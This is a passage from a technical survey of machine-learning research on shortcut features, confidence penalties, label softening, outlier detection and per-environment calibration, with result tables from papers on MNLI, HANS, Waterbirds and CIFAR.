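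RCAD could still weaken a shortcut indirectly. Bayat and colleagues found that a network trained in the standard way can keep relying on a shortcut by using noise to memorise the examples that break it. If RCAD stopped the network from using that noise, the network might need the stable feature to fit those examples. This would require the training data to contain some such examples, and neither the theorem nor the experiments test it.

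Some other distortions leave features that do behave like shortcuts. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cut pictures into square patches and shuffled or rotated the patches. People could rarely recognise the results, but vision transformers often classified them correctly with high confidence.

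To find out what kind of features survived shuffling, they trained a network only on shuffled pictures. It reached 79.1% on normal ImageNet pictures, about 5 points less than a normally trained network. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, it lost 17 points. The surviving features were therefore useful throughout the training distribution but much less reliable outside it, which makes them closer to shortcuts than to chance correlations.

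They then trained networks to give every class equal probability on pictures with rotated patches, while learning the normal pictures as usual. The results for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, were:

| Test set | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted pictures) | 50.8% | 52.4% |
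| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 20.3% | 21.4% |

All four scores improved, but the gains on shifted data were small compared with the losses caused by the shifts. Low confidence may not be essential to the method. Qin and colleagues also tried a loss that only pushes apart the predictions for the normal and distorted pictures. It worked better than the equal-probabilities loss on a version of the network with larger patches, but worse on the version in the table.

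### Raising confidence can also remove spurious features

Setlur and colleagues took their linear model from *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020), which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. That paper proves that *raising* confidence on extra inputs can drive the weights on spurious features to zero.

Their extra inputs are real, unlabelled data from a new distribution. The spurious features correlate with the label in the original training data but are unrelated to it in the new data. Training starts from the original model and minimises the entropy of its predictions on the new data. This is a form of self-training, because making a prediction more confident has the same effect as treating the model's own answer as the correct label.

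The table of logits above also explains this result. If the stable feature is strong in the new data, the logits lie far from zero. The spurious features are no longer correlated with the label, so they only add spread to the logits. At a distance of 3 from zero, reducing this spread lowers the average of $e^{-|z|}$, so minimising entropy shrinks the spurious weights.

RCAD and self-training therefore agree about the mathematics but use different inputs. RCAD's large step cancels most of the stable feature, while the unlabelled data keep it. In the linear model there are four cases:

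| Extra inputs | Effect of raising confidence | Effect of lowering confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature strong, spurious features unrelated to the label | Spurious weights fall (self-training) | Spurious weights rise (RCAD with a very small step) |
| Stable feature cancelled or unused | Spurious weights rise (failed self-training) | Spurious weights fall (RCAD with a large step) |

Chen and colleagues describe how the method fails when the original model ignores the stable feature. The model's logits on new data are then centred on zero, and it can become more confident only by putting more weight on the spurious features. A small group of examples with such logits can cause harm even when the model classifies all the others correctly, because its very confident predictions have almost no influence on further training. The proof therefore assumes that the original model is reasonably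 accurate on the new data and does not depend too much on the spurious features. It also assumes that the stable feature has a fairly smooth distribution within each class, without isolated clusters.

Their experiments support the need for a good starting model. In one, a network learned to classify gender from CelebA pictures in which hair colour matched gender perfectly. Self-training on unlabelled pictures without this correlation raised its accuracy on such pictures from 81% to 88%. On a ten-class version of coloured MNIST, where colour matched the digit in 95% of the original training pictures, self-training raised accuracy on new data from 82% to 91%. When colour matched the digit in 97% of the original training pictures, the original network scored only 72% on the new data, and self-training lowered this to 67%.

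Unlike the experiments on RCAD, these involve real shortcuts, and removing those shortcuts took extra data in which the correlation was absent. RCAD makes its distorted inputs from the training set, so it has no such independent information about which features are stable.

### When confident predictions rest on the shortcut

Self-training can seriously harm a model whose confident predictions depend on the shortcut. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examined Tent, which keeps adjusting a network during testing to minimise the entropy of its predictions. The figures below are worst-group accuracies.

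| Method | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 64.9% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| DeYO | 73.9% | 67.4% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy within the worst group was lowest for the quarter of pictures with the lowest entropy. The model tended to focus on the bird when it was right and on the background when it was confidently wrong. Raising its confidence in those mistakes therefore reinforces the shortcut.

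The paper proves that, for a linear model, confidence alone is not enough to identify the harmful pictures. Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1. Minimising entropy on a picture moves the weights towards that picture's features if the model predicts the positive class, and away from them if it predicts the negative class. The picture is harmful if this reduces the gap between the average logits of the two true classes.

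Suppose that in the test data the shape feature averages 0.6 higher in the positive class than in the negative one, and the background feature 0.6 lower. Take two pictures that the model assigns to the positive class:

- Shape 0.9 and background 0.3: the gap changes in proportion to 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.36, so the picture helps.
- Shape 0.3 and background 0.9: the gap changes in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.36, so the picture does harm.

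If the model gives both features equal weight, the two pictures have the same logit and therefore the same entropy. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the background would have the same average in both classes, and neither picture would do harm.

The paper's method, DeYO, checks whether a prediction depends on shape by shuffling patches of the image and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class drops. It then raises confidence only on images where the drop is large and the entropy was already low. The method greatly improved worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but it relies on knowing in advance that shape is a stable feature.

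*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tested methods that maintain several different adaptations of a network, using datasets that included Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. The most successful method used gradients to keep the adaptations different. The results are average accuracies, which can hide a large loss in the worst group. When Tent lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 10.8 points, average accuracy fell by only 0.2.

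## Does it help to soften labels only on examples that a shortcut explains?

Some methods first look for training examples whose labels a shortcut could explain, then lower the target confidence on only those examples. In language tasks, this raised accuracy by about two to eight percentage points on tests designed so that a known shortcut fails. Giving the same examples less weight in training helps about as much, but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary tests more. The main difficulty is finding these examples, especially when the shortcut is unknown.

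### Sentences that share their words

Most of this work uses MultiNLI (MNLI), the sentence-pair task in which negation words are a shortcut. Each of its 392,702 training pairs is labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Word overlap is another shortcut, because the label is usually "entails" when the sentences share most of their words.

HANS is a test set of 30,000 artificial pairs in which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. Each pair has only two possible answers, entailed or not, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

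Most of the experiments start from BERT, a pre-trained language model that was standard at the time. In *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), BERT with standard training scored 84.3% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 61.1% on HANS.

### From a shortcut score to a softer label

Their method, confidence regularisation, has four steps.

1. Train a detector, a deliberately limited model that sees only the shortcut. For HANS, this was a small classifier that received measures of word overlap. The probability it gives to the correct label is the example's shortcut score, $\beta$.
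2. Train a teacher, here an ordinary BERT, on the full data and record its probabilities $\hat{p}$ for every training example.
3. Flatten those probabilities according to the score:

$$s_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

4. Train a student, with the same design as the teacher, on the flattened probabilities instead of the original labels.

Suppose the teacher gives the three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the first class is correct.

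| Shortcut score | Target for entailment | Target for neutral | Target for contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ = 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

A low score leaves the teacher's answer almost unchanged, and a score of 1 would make all three targets equal. The formula amounts to temperature scaling of the training targets, with a separate temperature, $1/(1-\beta)$, for each example.

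The main alternative, reweighting, keeps the original label and multiplies the example's loss by $1-\beta$. The next table compares the two methods' gradients on the correct class's logit for the example with a score of 0.9. As before, a negative gradient means training raises the logit.

| Student's probability for the correct class | Reweighting | Softened target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.36 |
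| 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 | −0.01 | +0.49 |

When the student assigns equal probabilities, softening and reweighting push it about equally hard. If the student gets the example wrong, softening corrects it almost four times as strongly as reweighting, which may be why softening preserves ordinary accuracy better. If the student becomes very confident, softening lowers its confidence, while reweighting does almost nothing.

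Softening can in principle go too far. For example, suppose a linear model has two classes, the stable feature and the shortcut are each +1 or −1, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. A detector that uses only the shortcut gives scores of 0.9 to examples that follow it and 0.1 to exceptions. If the teacher's lead is 5 on every example, softening reduces the target lead to 0.5 on examples that follow the shortcut and 4.5 on exceptions. The only weights that produce both leads are 2.5 on the stable feature and −2 on the shortcut. The student classifies both kinds of example correctly, but it would predict against the shortcut whenever the stable feature was unclear. Margin control uses equal leads as its target, which would put the shortcut's weight at zero.

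### When the shortcut is known

Confidence regularisation raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, averaged over five runs, and left accuracy on MNLI at 84.3%. The method has no settings to tune, so the gain did not come from tuning on HANS. But the detector's features were chosen with knowledge of the shortcut HANS tests.

Product of experts, a related method, adds the detector's log-probabilities to the main model's during training, as memorisation-aware training does, and then discards the detector. The method reached 69.2% accuracy on HANS but was 1.6 points less accurate than BERT on the ordinary MNLI test set.

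Some of the gain did not depend on identifying suspicious examples. When Utama and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, without shortcut scores, it scored 64.4% on HANS, which accounts for 3.3 points of the 8-point gain. Reweighting examples by the flattened probability of the correct label, without soft targets, gave 65.3%.

The second task was FEVER, in which a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence. Certain words in the claim often indicate the answer. The FEVER-Symmetric test set removes this shortcut and has two versions.

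| Training | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Reweighting | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |

Reweighting was slightly better when the shortcut failed, and softening was slightly better on ordinary data.

### Finding suspicious examples without knowing the shortcut

A hand-built detector can't catch a shortcut that nobody has noticed. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) instead used the fact that networks learn shortcuts early. They gave 30% of the MNLI examples a code that usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test examples with the right code and almost 0% on those with a wrong one.

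Their detector is therefore a copy of BERT that is trained on a small random sample and then scores the remaining examples. A single pass over 5,000 examples gave a detector whose confidence values were mostly around 0.4, too low to separate the examples well. Three passes over 2,000 examples made it much more confident, and over-confidence is useful in the detector even though the student is supposed to avoid it.

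This paper gives the cleanest comparison with reweighting, because every method used the same kind of detector. Reweighting scored 81.4% on MNLI and 68.6% on HANS, while confidence regularisation, which softens the labels, scored 83.9% and 67.7%. Softening therefore scored 2.5 points higher on the ordinary pairs in MNLI and 0.9 points lower on HANS.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for suspicious words. They ranked each word $w$ by its local mutual information with a label $y$:

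$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The score used to rank words is high for common words that occur mostly with one label, such as "not" with "contradiction". Integrated gradients then estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. An example is suspicious if either of its two most influential words is in the top 5% of the ranking, which was true of 51% of MNLI examples and 27% of FEVER examples. An example is also more suspicious if its influential words were already the same after the first pass through the data.

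The method adds the two signals to get a score, then uses that score to flatten the teacher's probabilities by the same formula as before. The student's target is 80% flattened probabilities and 20% original label, so with three classes, the correct one keeps a target of 0.47 even for the most suspicious example. Du and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy on shifted test sets, including HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, and preserved ordinary accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, it also partly prevented BERT from learning a planted shortcut, a quotation mark added to 10% of the "entails" examples.

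### Two later methods

In *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, He, Deng and colleagues (2024) use a teacher model's confidence to detect examples that a shortcut may explain. If the teacher's confidence in a training example exceeds 0.9, their method, Soft Label Encoding, moves part of the label to an extra dummy class. For example, a three-class label of (0, 1, 0) might become (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4). The dummy class plays no part in predictions after training.

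There are two reasons to doubt that this works as a targeted confidence penalty. First, more than 90% of the teacher's predictions on ordinary FEVER test data passed the threshold, as did about 80% on the shifted sets. The method therefore probably softens most training labels, which makes it closer to label smoothing. Second, the wrong real classes still have a target of zero. The loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead over them grows, so nothing limits the student's confidence once the dummy class is removed.

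Divergence-Based Regularization, from Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, leaves the labels alone. It finds the three most influential words in each example and sometimes masks them, more often when a small model can predict the label confidently from those words alone. The loss then penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and masked versions:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}},\, p_{\text{original}})$$

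The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two distributions are identical, so even a very confident prediction incurs no penalty if masking doesn't change it. Unlike label smoothing, this penalty therefore depends on which words produced the prediction. Confidence still fell after training, as one would expect if some of it had depended on the masked words.

Masking influential words may remove real evidence for the label, such as "excellent" in a film review. When Li and colleagues masked words in every example instead of only in suspicious examples, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.9% on MNLI and from 68.6% to 67.4% on HANS.

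The table collects the BERT results (accuracy in %). Symmetric here means version 2.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.3–84.5 | 61.1–62.4 | 85.6–85.8 | 62.2–64.4 |
| Reweighting, shallow detector | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| Confidence regularisation, known shortcut | 84.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow detector | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 |
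| Soft Label Encoding | 81.2 | 68.1 | 87.5 | 66.9 |
| Divergence-Based Regularization | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 66.4 |

The numbers come from different papers whose baselines differ by up to 2.2 points, so the order of the methods on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric means little. The differences on MNLI are larger. Reweighting and Soft Label Encoding both lost about three points on it, while the other three methods lost almost nothing. None of the methods came close to eliminating the gap between MNLI and HANS.

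### When the detector flags too much

A shortcut detector can fail by flagging too many examples. This happened with Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the training pairs, and 53% had a shortcut score above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets were therefore almost uniform, which left the student model little to learn from.

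The matching test set, PAWS, contains pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. Confidence regularisation with the hand-built detector raised accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates only from 9.8% to 19.8%, so there was no sign of the over-correction seen in the linear example. Product of experts reached 49.9%, but its accuracy on PAWS duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation's fell only to 91.0%. Divergence-Based Regularization also improved overall PAWS accuracy less than reweighting did (from 33.5% to 41.8%, against 57.4%), but it was more accurate on ordinary pairs (90.7% against 85.2%).

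Adding examples that break the shortcut helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs in the training data, confidence regularisation scored 77.1% on the remaining pairs, compared with 71.6% for standard training.

A detector can also be too capable. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) tested this on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added a shortcut to 30% of the training images, either a three-pixel coloured line or a faint noise pattern. One detector was a tiny network with a single convolutional layer, and the other was as large as the main network. They checked how well each detector's scores separated images with the shortcut from the rest.

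The tiny network's scores correctly sorted about 91% of the images into those with and without the shortcut, and the large network's scores correctly sorted 70%. Calling every image clean would also be right 70% of the time, since that share had no shortcut, so the large network's scores were useless for detecting it. The large network had presumably learned to classify both kinds of image. This is another reason to be cautious about Soft Label Encoding, whose detector is a full-sized teacher.

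Dagaev and colleagues used the scores to reweight examples, not to soften labels. With the tiny detector, the main network did almost equally well whether the shortcut was helpful, absent or misleading. With the large detector, it did worse on images without the shortcut than a network trained the standard way. Even the tiny detector helped less on easy pairs such as frogs and ships, possibly because it could learn some of the real differences between them.

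There is no rule for choosing the right capacity. Language researchers have made similar choices. *Less is Better* (2022) lists one method that uses Tiny-BERT, a much smaller version of BERT, as its detector. All these detectors rely on the assumption that easy-to-learn features are shortcuts. If a stable feature is also easy to learn, they will flag the examples that show it most clearly.

### Over-confidence inside the network

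Researchers can also look for shortcuts inside the network. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) attached small classifiers, called probes, to the intermediate layers of networks that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They added artificial shortcuts to the training images and compared each layer's confidence with that of a network trained on clean images.

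The networks trained with shortcuts were over-confident by comparison. Faint noise across the whole image raised confidence in the earliest layers, while a small square raised it mainly in later layers, probably because recognising a shape takes more processing.

The signal also depends on the validation data, which determine when training stops. In DenseNet-121, a larger network, the signal was weak when the shortcut was equally common in both classes of the validation set, and much stronger when the validation set had the same correlation as the training set. Boland and colleagues suggest that balanced validation data stopped training before the network fully depended on the shortcut. In practice, validation data usually share the training set's shortcuts, which would make them easier to detect. But measuring the excess confidence requires a clean network for comparison, and anyone with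 the data to train one may not need the warning.

They tested two treatments, one of which trains the student's probes to match those of a teacher trained on a small set of clean images. The other is a pure confidence penalty that pushes every intermediate probe towards equal probabilities. In the table, the shortcut matched the label in every training image. The first number in each cell is the area under the ROC curve on test images where the shortcut was uninformative. The second is the gap in detection rates between sick patients whose images followed the shortcut and those whose images contradicted it, so lower is better.

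| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Confidence penalty | 0.64 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.14 |
| Clean teacher | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.03 |
| Standard, on clean images | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.02 |

The clean teacher gave better overall results, but the confidence penalty did surprisingly well given that the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. A penalty on the final logits alone could not have favoured the stable feature. A penalty on intermediate layers discourages the use of features the network can detect early, and here that was mostly the shortcut.

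The balanced validation set may have helped by stopping training at a good moment. It can't be the whole explanation, because a model given standard training with the same validation set still followed the shortcut almost completely. When Boland and colleagues used validation data that shared the shortcut, the clean teacher still reduced the gap in detection rates, but they did not test the confidence penalty with such data.

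### Well calibrated on a shortcut

Confidence regularisation also improved calibration, cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary MNLI pairs from 9.0% to 5.4%. This is a separate benefit, as the classifier that guessed hair colour from gender showed.

*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) looked for the same combination of good calibration and heavy shortcut use in five language models on eight classification tasks. Following Du and colleagues, it counted a prediction as shortcut-based if its most influential words were also among the top 5% for the predicted label. On AG News, where models sort news stories by topic, 92–97% of predictions met this definition, yet every model had an ECE of 0.01. The words were good guides to the topic in the test set, so confident answers based on them were usually right. They could also mislead. For example, one model filed a story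 about US relations with "oil-rich" Venezuela under business instead of world news.

The definition is broad enough to include words that are reasonable evidence, such as "President" in world news and "awesome" in a positive review, so the true share of harmful shortcuts must be lower.

Bihani and Rayz go further and conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. Their results only partly support this. On a grammar task, BERT used shortcuts in more of its predictions than DeBERTa (67% against 54%) and was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.11 against 0.22). On question classification, BERT again used more shortcuts (97% against 95%) but was worse calibrated (0.39 against 0.03).

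Some of the calibration figures for two-class tasks also look doubtful. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.90 to 0.95 but an ECE of 0.44 or more. Confidence in a two-class task is never below 0.5, so an ECE that high would require confidence close to 0.5 on nearly every correct answer, which is unusual for fine-tuned models. The AG News result doesn't depend on these figures, and it is enough to show that a low ECE on ordinary test data isn't evidence that a model has given up its shortcuts.

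## Do models that are less sure of unfamiliar inputs also answer them better?

Some unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the classes a network was trained on, such as a picture of a house number given to a network that sorts animals and vehicles. No answer is right, so the network should report low confidence, and people can then set the input aside. Other unfamiliar inputs belong to one of the trained classes but look different from the training data, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. These have a right answer, but low confidence doesn't by itself lead the network to choose it.

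Penalising a network's confidence on outliers can make it much better at flagging them, though this works less well for outliers that resemble the training data. The penalty generally doesn't improve accuracy. Calibrating a network separately in each of several training environments has raised accuracy on shifted data, and so has averaging networks that are about equally confident.

### Confidence far from the training data

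Most image networks use ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if an input to such a network moves far enough in almost any direction, the network's confidence in its answer approaches 100%.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
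2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the input can't leave one and come back. As there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one region for good.
3. In that region the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are fixed. The gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the confidence approaches 1.

The argument fails only if two rows of $V$ are identical, which is very unlikely in a trained network. With two classes and a logit gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha$ = 2 and 0.99995 at $\alpha$ = 20. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because if the logits are divided by $T$, the input reaches the same confidence by moving about $T$ times further. Radial basis function networks, by contrast, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training examples, because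 their outputs fade with distance.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Even so, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training had an average confidence of 0.83 on smoothed random noise, compared with 0.95 on real test images.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues' first remedy fills half of each training batch with noise images $u$ and penalises the network's confidence on them:

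$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_k \log p_k(u)$$

They call this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first uses PGD to find the point near each noise image where the network is most confident, then applies the penalty there. RCAD also trains networks to have low confidence on artificial inputs, but its purpose is to raise ordinary accuracy.

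The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks. The last four columns show the share of outliers that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, so lower is better.

| Training | Test error | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.9% | 78.3% | 71.5% | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| CEDA | 8.9% | 14.6% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
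| ACET | 8.4% | 11.8% | 71.1% | 67.7% | 0.0% |

Both methods solved the problem for the kind of noise used in training and mostly solved it for house numbers. They made no real difference for CIFAR-100 or classroom photographs, which look more like CIFAR-10 images. Test error barely changed, and on each of the three other training sets it changed by less than one percentage point.

The theorem also still applies to networks trained with the penalty. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8 after standard training and 45 after ACET. On CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 in both cases.

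### Real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the noise with large collections of real images. Their method, outlier exposure, fine-tunes a trained network to classify its usual data correctly while giving every class equal probability on the collected images. They tested the network on outliers from other datasets.

Outlier exposure reduced the share of familiar images wrongly rejected as outliers. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, this share fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100 and from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet. The method also worked on text from 20 Newsgroups, where the share of familiar documents wrongly rejected fell from 42.4% to 4.9% with a threshold that catches 90% of outliers.

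The outliers used in training don't have to resemble those in the test. A house-number network trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis and street-sign letters. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. This failure fits CEDA's CIFAR-100 and classroom results, but not its success on house numbers.

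Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the penalty to improve classification. They chose its weight so that it would have a negligible effect on accuracy.

### Outliers from optimal transport

In a newer method, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) generate their own outlier images where a network is likely to confuse two classes. They call these images OTIS in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*.

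1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each training image into a short vector $y_i$.
2. Optimal transport matches a uniform cloud of points to these vectors at the lowest total squared distance, with an equal share of the cloud for each vector. A point $z$ goes to the vector with the highest value of $\langle y_i, z\rangle + h_i$, where the offsets $h_i$ keep the shares equal. This divides the cloud into cells.
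3. Where two cells meet, a tiny move in $z$ switches it from one vector to another. The method keeps the 10% of boundaries where the two vectors differ most in direction.
4. It blends the two vectors on either side of such a boundary and decodes the result into an image, which typically has features of more than one class.

Half of each training batch then consists of these images, and the network is trained to give every class equal probability on them. Choosing boundaries at random, or blending images without using boundaries, left the network more confident on outliers.

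Tang and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods. The next table gives each CIFAR-10 network's test error and its average confidence on three sets of outliers.

| Training | Test error | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8% | 84% | 86% | 77% |
| CEDA | 8.6% | 72% | 80% | 61% |
| ACET | 6.9% | 82% | 82% | 65% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.8% | 56% | 81% | 69% |
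| OTIS | 7.5% | 13% | 65% | 30% |

OTIS lowered confidence the most and needed no outside images. The older methods did worse here than in their own papers. For example, average confidence on house numbers with ACET was 82% here, compared with the 26% reported by Hein and colleagues. Such comparisons therefore depend heavily on how each method is implemented.

Test error rose with OTIS on all six training sets, although the paper describes the method as not sacrificing accuracy. The error increased from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the training set, the share of outliers accepted fell only from 52.8% to 49.2% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, and rose slightly on a set of textures.

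OTIS lowered confidence on outliers but raised it on ordinary ImageNet test pictures, from an average of 79.7% to 88.9%, while accuracy fell to 73.6%. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 15 points, up from about 4. The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 2.7% for ImageNet, which doesn't fit these figures, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

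### Outliers that contain the shortcut

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested outliers that contain the shortcut, unlike the outliers discussed so far. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background, which serves as the shortcut, matched the type of bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of pictures, then showed them pictures of land and water with no bird. The table gives the share of these outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. The threshold applies to a score computed from the logits, which usually detects outliers better than confidence does.

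| Outliers | Match in 50% | Match in 70% | Match in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

When the background matches the bird in 50% of pictures, it doesn't help predict the bird, yet these networks already accepted 60% of the empty landscapes. Most of the problem may therefore be that the landscapes look like the training pictures. The correlation added about 14 points, but the standard deviation across the four training runs was about 12 points.

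The networks' answers are clearer evidence of a shortcut. They classified an average of 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. Ming and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise grey hair and 83% of grey-haired people were men. The networks accepted 71% of pictures of bald men as familiar and classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

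Better detection scores helped much less with landscapes without birds than with ordinary outliers. One such score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. On Waterbirds with a 70% match between bird type and background, it accepted 0.8% of ordinary outliers, compared with 47.5% for plain confidence. It accepted 69.4% of landscapes without birds, compared with 74.7% for plain confidence. The best of the five scores accepted 58.3% of these landscapes.

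These scores all came from networks with standard training. An outlier penalty that included empty landscapes might do better, and in a linear model it could remove the shortcut. If the logit is a weighted sum of a bird feature and a background feature, the model can have low confidence on an empty lake only if the background has little weight. Random noise contains neither feature, so penalising confidence on it doesn't reduce the background's weight. A deep network could instead satisfy the penalty by detecting whether a bird is present, lowering its confidence if there isn't one, and still using the background to classify the bird if there is.

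### Disagreement between networks

Another way to recognise unfamiliar inputs is to train several networks and see whether they agree. The standard method splits the uncertainty of their averaged prediction $\bar p$ into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}) + \text{disagreement}$$

The first part is the average entropy of the $M$ networks' individual predictions. With three networks and three classes, if every network gives each class a probability of one third, the total is 1.10 and the disagreement is zero. If each network is certain of a different class, the total is still 1.10, but all of it is disagreement.

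Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied how shortcuts affect this split. They trained groups of three small networks to sort handwritten digits into 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. In some training sets, a colour indicated the class. They tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes.

Without a shortcut, both parts of the uncertainty varied widely from one zero to another. When every training image was coloured, each network was almost fully confident about nearly all of the zeros, but the networks chose different classes. Each had learned to rely on colour, so its predictions without colour probably depended on chance differences in training. A shortcut of a single coloured pixel had a similar but weaker effect. When every training image contained that pixel, the networks started to agree again later in training.

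The networks with high disagreement on the zeros had learned much less about digits, although their disagreement looks like a useful warning. The next table shows their accuracy on uncoloured digits from the three known classes, where guessing gives 33%.

| Share of training images with colour | Accuracy without colour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% |

The networks generally disagreed less on these digits than on zeros, but disagreement was still high among the least certain predictions when colour had perfectly predicted the label in training.

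Wimmer and colleagues did not test digits in a misleading colour, which is the more dangerous case. They point out that the networks may not disagree at all if they all learn the same shortcut. Three networks that all classify red digits as "1–3" should agree on a red 8 as confidently as on a red 2. Disagreement can then show that an input lacks the shortcut feature, but not that the feature is misleading.

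### Calibration in every environment

The methods described so far are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, instead use calibration to find networks that should classify such inputs correctly. Their method needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, with a record of which environment each example came from.

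Suppose a network gives a group of patients a 90% probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of them are ill, and in another 95%. If the groups are the same size, the network is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But its output means different things in the two hospitals, which suggests that it depends on a feature whose link to illness varies. Wald and colleagues therefore require calibration in each environment $e$ separately:

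$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=p,\, E=e] = p$$

The Colored MNIST training data has two halves, in which colour predicts the label correctly 90% and 80% of the time. A classifier that uses only colour and always reports a confidence of 0.85 is calibrated on the pooled data but off by 0.05 in each half. A classifier that uses only shape, with a confidence of 0.75, is calibrated in both halves.

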